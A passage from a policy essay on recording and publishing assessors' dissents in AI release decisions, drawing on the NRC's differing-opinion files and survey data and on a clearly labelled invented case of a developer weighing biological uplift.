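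The timing of the release also matters. The government declassified parts of the estimate only after the war. When the Senate committee published its report in 2004, the pages on how the white paper had misled the public were blacked out, and the CIA was reviewing them for release, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. The CIA, which had published the white paper, therefore helped decide when people could read the criticism of it. By the time the dissents were released, they could help voters judge the officials but could no longer affect the vote on the war.

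### The nuclear regulator's dissent files

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, has a better procedure for disagreements that may involve classified or security-sensitive material. An employee who disagrees with an established agency position can file a "differing professional opinion" under the rules in NRC (2023), a staff directive.

A panel, normally of three people, investigates. The chair usually comes from another office and can't be the dissenter's first- or second-level supervisor. The dissenter can suggest members, and one of the people suggested should normally be on the panel. Before starting, the panel writes a summary of the issues and asks the dissenter to agree to it, which makes the panel less likely to rebut a claim the dissenter never made. The panel reports to the head of the office concerned, who decides and must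 explain the decision clearly enough for an independent reader to follow. A dissenter who loses can appeal to the agency's top executive or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

During a dispute, only a limited group can see the documents. When the dispute ends, the agency puts the submission, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal into one case file and keeps it for 30 years. The program's manager asks the dissenters whether they want the agency to consider releasing the file, and they can ask the agency to remove their names. If a related paper goes to the commissioners, the dissent file must go with it.

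One such file, the NRC's *DPO-2008-001* (2010), concerns the agency's plan to close a long-running safety issue about debris blocking emergency cooling in reactors. The panel reported in March 2009, and the agency decided the appeal in November. The dissenter asked for public release the following March, according to the NRC's list of the documents. The file came out on June 1, 2010, and includes the panel's report, the managers' reply to the appeal and the final decision.

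The NRC's procedure has a serious weakness that an AI rule shouldn't copy. The official who decided the dispute also has the final say on which parts of the file to release, after consulting the agency's lawyers. Outsiders can still request a withheld file under the Freedom of Information Act, but they have no such right against a private company. A developer that controlled the redactions would therefore face no similar check.

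The NRC's program is also slow. The agency aims to decide a dispute within 135 business days, or about six months, and an appeal can add nearly four more. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a policy group that promotes advanced reactors, wrote that the agency should hear differing views without letting them consume "disproportionate resources". A developer that releases models every few months could hardly wait for a panel each time. It could require only a signed dissent and a written answer before release, and investigate afterward. The NRC's program also tends to come after a decision, since it mostly concerns positions the agency has already adopted. Staff use a separate "non-concurrence" process to object beforehand.

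The dissent files may become more important to people who challenge reactor licenses. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that on November 3, 2026, the NRC published a rule that removes the staff's hearing file from the documents it must disclose in contested cases and lets participants leave out certain internal communications.

### An invented example

The company, people, numbers and rules in this example are invented, to show how the parts could fit together.

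A developer called Larkfield wants to release a model and must decide whether it would significantly help novices grow a dangerous virus. In a trial, 40 biology students attempt a similar procedure with a harmless virus, 20 using the model and 20 using ordinary web search. Nine succeed with the model and six without it.

Three assessors file signed reviews before they meet. Two think the model has not crossed Larkfield's threshold, because luck could easily produce a gap of three students. The virologist disagrees, because a trial with 20 people in each group can't rule out that the model raises the success rate by as much as 40 percentage points. In the recordings, she also saw the model help several students past a step where beginners usually fail. Her review names the step and explains what the model told them.

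The chief executive sides with the majority. He writes that Larkfield's safeguards block most such requests, and that he would change his mind if a repeat trial with 100 people in each group found a gap of 15 points or more. Larkfield then releases the model.

| Document | Filed | Public 30 days after release | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of reviews, with each recommendation and a hash of each review | Day of the decision | All of it | Nothing |
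| The two majority reviews | Before the assessors meet | Everything except the test materials | Test materials |
| The virologist's review | Before the assessors meet | Her recommendation, her statistical argument, and a sentence she wrote saying that the model helped with a difficult step | Two pages identifying the step and the model's advice |
| The chief executive's decision | Before release | All of it, including the result that would change his mind | Nothing |

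On day 30, a reader who knows no virology can check the statistical part of the dissent with a calculator. A statistician could point out that the majority treated a trial too small to detect an effect as evidence of no effect. The biological part depends on the sealed pages, so readers would have to rely on someone who has read them.

Larkfield gives the complete file to a government AI institute. This is a fairly small step, because several developers already share details of their evaluations with such institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* A panel made up of a government biosecurity official, a virologist with no ties to Larkfield and a third member nominated by the dissenting virologist decides whether to unseal the pages. The panel meets every two years, or sooner if the repeat trial finishes or someone misuses the model. Larkfield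 can argue for keeping the pages sealed but has no vote. If they stay sealed, the panel publishes a short reason and the date of its next review.

If the chief executive had agreed with the virologist and kept the model for internal use, the 30-day clock would never have started. The list of reviews would have come out a year after the determination, and the dissents would have been those of the two assessors who thought the model was safe enough. Publishing only overruled warnings would give a distorted picture of how often assessors raise false alarms.

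Larkfield could still defeat these measures by hiring only virologists who tend to agree with it. The listed recommendations would then be unanimous for years, and outsiders could not tell whether that was because the models were safe or because the assessors were compliant.

### Would assessors stop writing?

A virologist who expects journalists to read her review may soften it or make her point only in conversation. The company would then lose an honest warning, and the public would learn little from the published review.

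There is little direct evidence on whether publication makes reviewers less willing to write dissents. The study of 174 FDA approvals shows that reviewers do write dissents that the agency will publish, but it covers approvals from 2011 onward, after the publication law, so it can't show whether they wrote more freely before. The Wildlife Society's *survey shows political influence on decisions* describes a 2018 survey sent to more than 63,000 federal scientists, which found relatively little perceived political pressure at the FDA and relatively more at the Environmental Protection Agency. This is mildly reassuring because the FDA publishes its staff's reviews, but political pressure isn't the same as reluctance to write, and the two agencies differ in many other ways.

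The NRC has asked its staff more relevant questions. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains an internal study that brings together two decades of surveys:

| Share of NRC staff who agreed | Earlier survey | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 45% (1998) | 77% |
| People can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
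| Management actively tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |

Staff confidence in speaking up therefore rose while the agency was releasing some dissent files, though the first two measures had not changed significantly since 2009. We can't credit publication for the rise, but it evidently didn't prevent it. In 2015 about 62% of staff said they would use the agency's formal dissent procedures and about 15% said they wouldn't. Of those who wouldn't, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as the reason.

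Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission filed only 28 differing professional opinions in roughly ten years, according to a post on the agency's blog (NRC, 2014), while the agency made hundreds or thousands of decisions a year. Most disagreements probably end in an ordinary conversation, as the agency intends. If an AI developer set up a similar process and received no dissents, that would not show that its assessors agreed.

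In the NRC's surveys, some staff reported fear of reprisal, and managers can punish a dissenter whether or not the public reads the dissent. Sealing a review therefore does nothing about that fear. It might still help someone who fears publicity, but the surveys don't measure how common that is.

### Retaliation against people who can't hide

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has written protections for staff who dissent, but it has still faced complaints of retaliation. In 1994, staff told surveyors that filing a dissent was "suicidal to your career". In 2010, the NRC's inspector general examined some staff complaints and confirmed that several people had received lower performance ratings right after filing a non-concurrence, but couldn't establish that the filing was the cause. The agency later surveyed people who had used its dissent procedures, and many believed they had suffered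 for it, for example by losing work or being passed over for career development. The group was small, and people who lost an argument may be more inclined to see a slight.

The NRC stressed in its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* that the internal study was not a consensus product, but it committed to acting on seven of the study's nine recommendations.

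Removing a dissenter's name may not protect them when few people could have written the dissent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) redacted some survey results from dissenters because so few people had answered. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, disputed that reason. He worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and had obtained an unredacted copy, which named nobody. But he worked out that nine people had probably answered the first survey and perhaps only one the second. Some dissenters' names are already public, so the agency's worry that respondents could be identified had some basis. At an AI company with one virologist, everyone there would know who wrote the virology review.

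A developer could also have an outside body compare dissenters' pay, ratings and assignments a year later with those of colleagues who agreed with the decision, much as the inspector general looked at ratings. The NRC also lets staff file a dissent through a manager who keeps their identity from everyone else involved. This might work for a large testing team but not for a lone specialist.

### Does a dissent give attackers useful information?

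A dissenter has more reason than the majority to include an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm. Larkfield's majority can report that the model didn't help enough, but the virologist has to explain how it did help, and her best evidence consists of details that shouldn't be published.

Releasing a dissenter's claim without the details solves much of this problem. Even the claim carries some risk, because an attacker can learn from it which model is worth trying. Developers already accept that risk, as Anthropic did in its system card for Claude Mythos 5. Adding that a company virologist judged a model more dangerous than her employer did would give an attacker little more.

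Releasing dissent later is harder for open-weight models, because the company can't tighten the safeguards on copies that people have already downloaded, and the dissent could point those people to an ability they hadn't noticed. An outside body should read the full dissent before the model is released, while the company can still act on it.

### Quotation and lawsuits

Developers can expect critics to quote a dissent and leave out the response to it. Outsiders do use dissents to criticize agencies' decisions. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, wrote about NRC staff who had formally opposed a decision on the Palo Verde nuclear plant. After one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test, the agency let the owner run the reactor for up to 62 days with only the other generator, although the license allowed ten. Publishing the panel's findings with the dissent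 lets readers check a critic's account against the agency's answer.

Institutions quote selectively too. In its 2014 blog post, the NRC reported that all nine dissenters who answered a survey felt management had heard their views, and that six had received awards. The NRC's internal study describes what appears to be the same survey, and adds that some of the dissenters believed the agency had reassigned them, excluded them from work or marked down their performance. Both accounts can be accurate, but someone who read only the blog post would have had the wrong impression of how dissenters fared. A developer that summarizes its own assessors' objections could easily mislead readers in the same way.

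Fear of lawsuits is harder to address because it is well founded. Shareholders sued over aducanumab and avacopan, and if a model contributed to an attack, the victims' lawyers would ask for every internal warning.

Keeping a review confidential wouldn't keep it out of a lawsuit, since a court can usually order a company to hand over relevant documents, even unpublished ones. A company's lawyers may therefore advise assessors to write less, or to send their concerns to the legal department so that the company can claim attorney-client privilege. Requiring each assessor to file a review would make both harder. Answering a dissent in writing would also give the company some protection, because a chief executive who considered the argument and gave a sensible reason for rejecting it looks better in court than one who can't show having read it.

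Legislators could reduce the temptation further by specifying that a recorded dissent isn't enough on its own to prove negligence. Plaintiffs would then need other evidence that the company had acted unreasonably. This rule would make honest reviews safer to write, but it could make it harder for people harmed by a model to win compensation.
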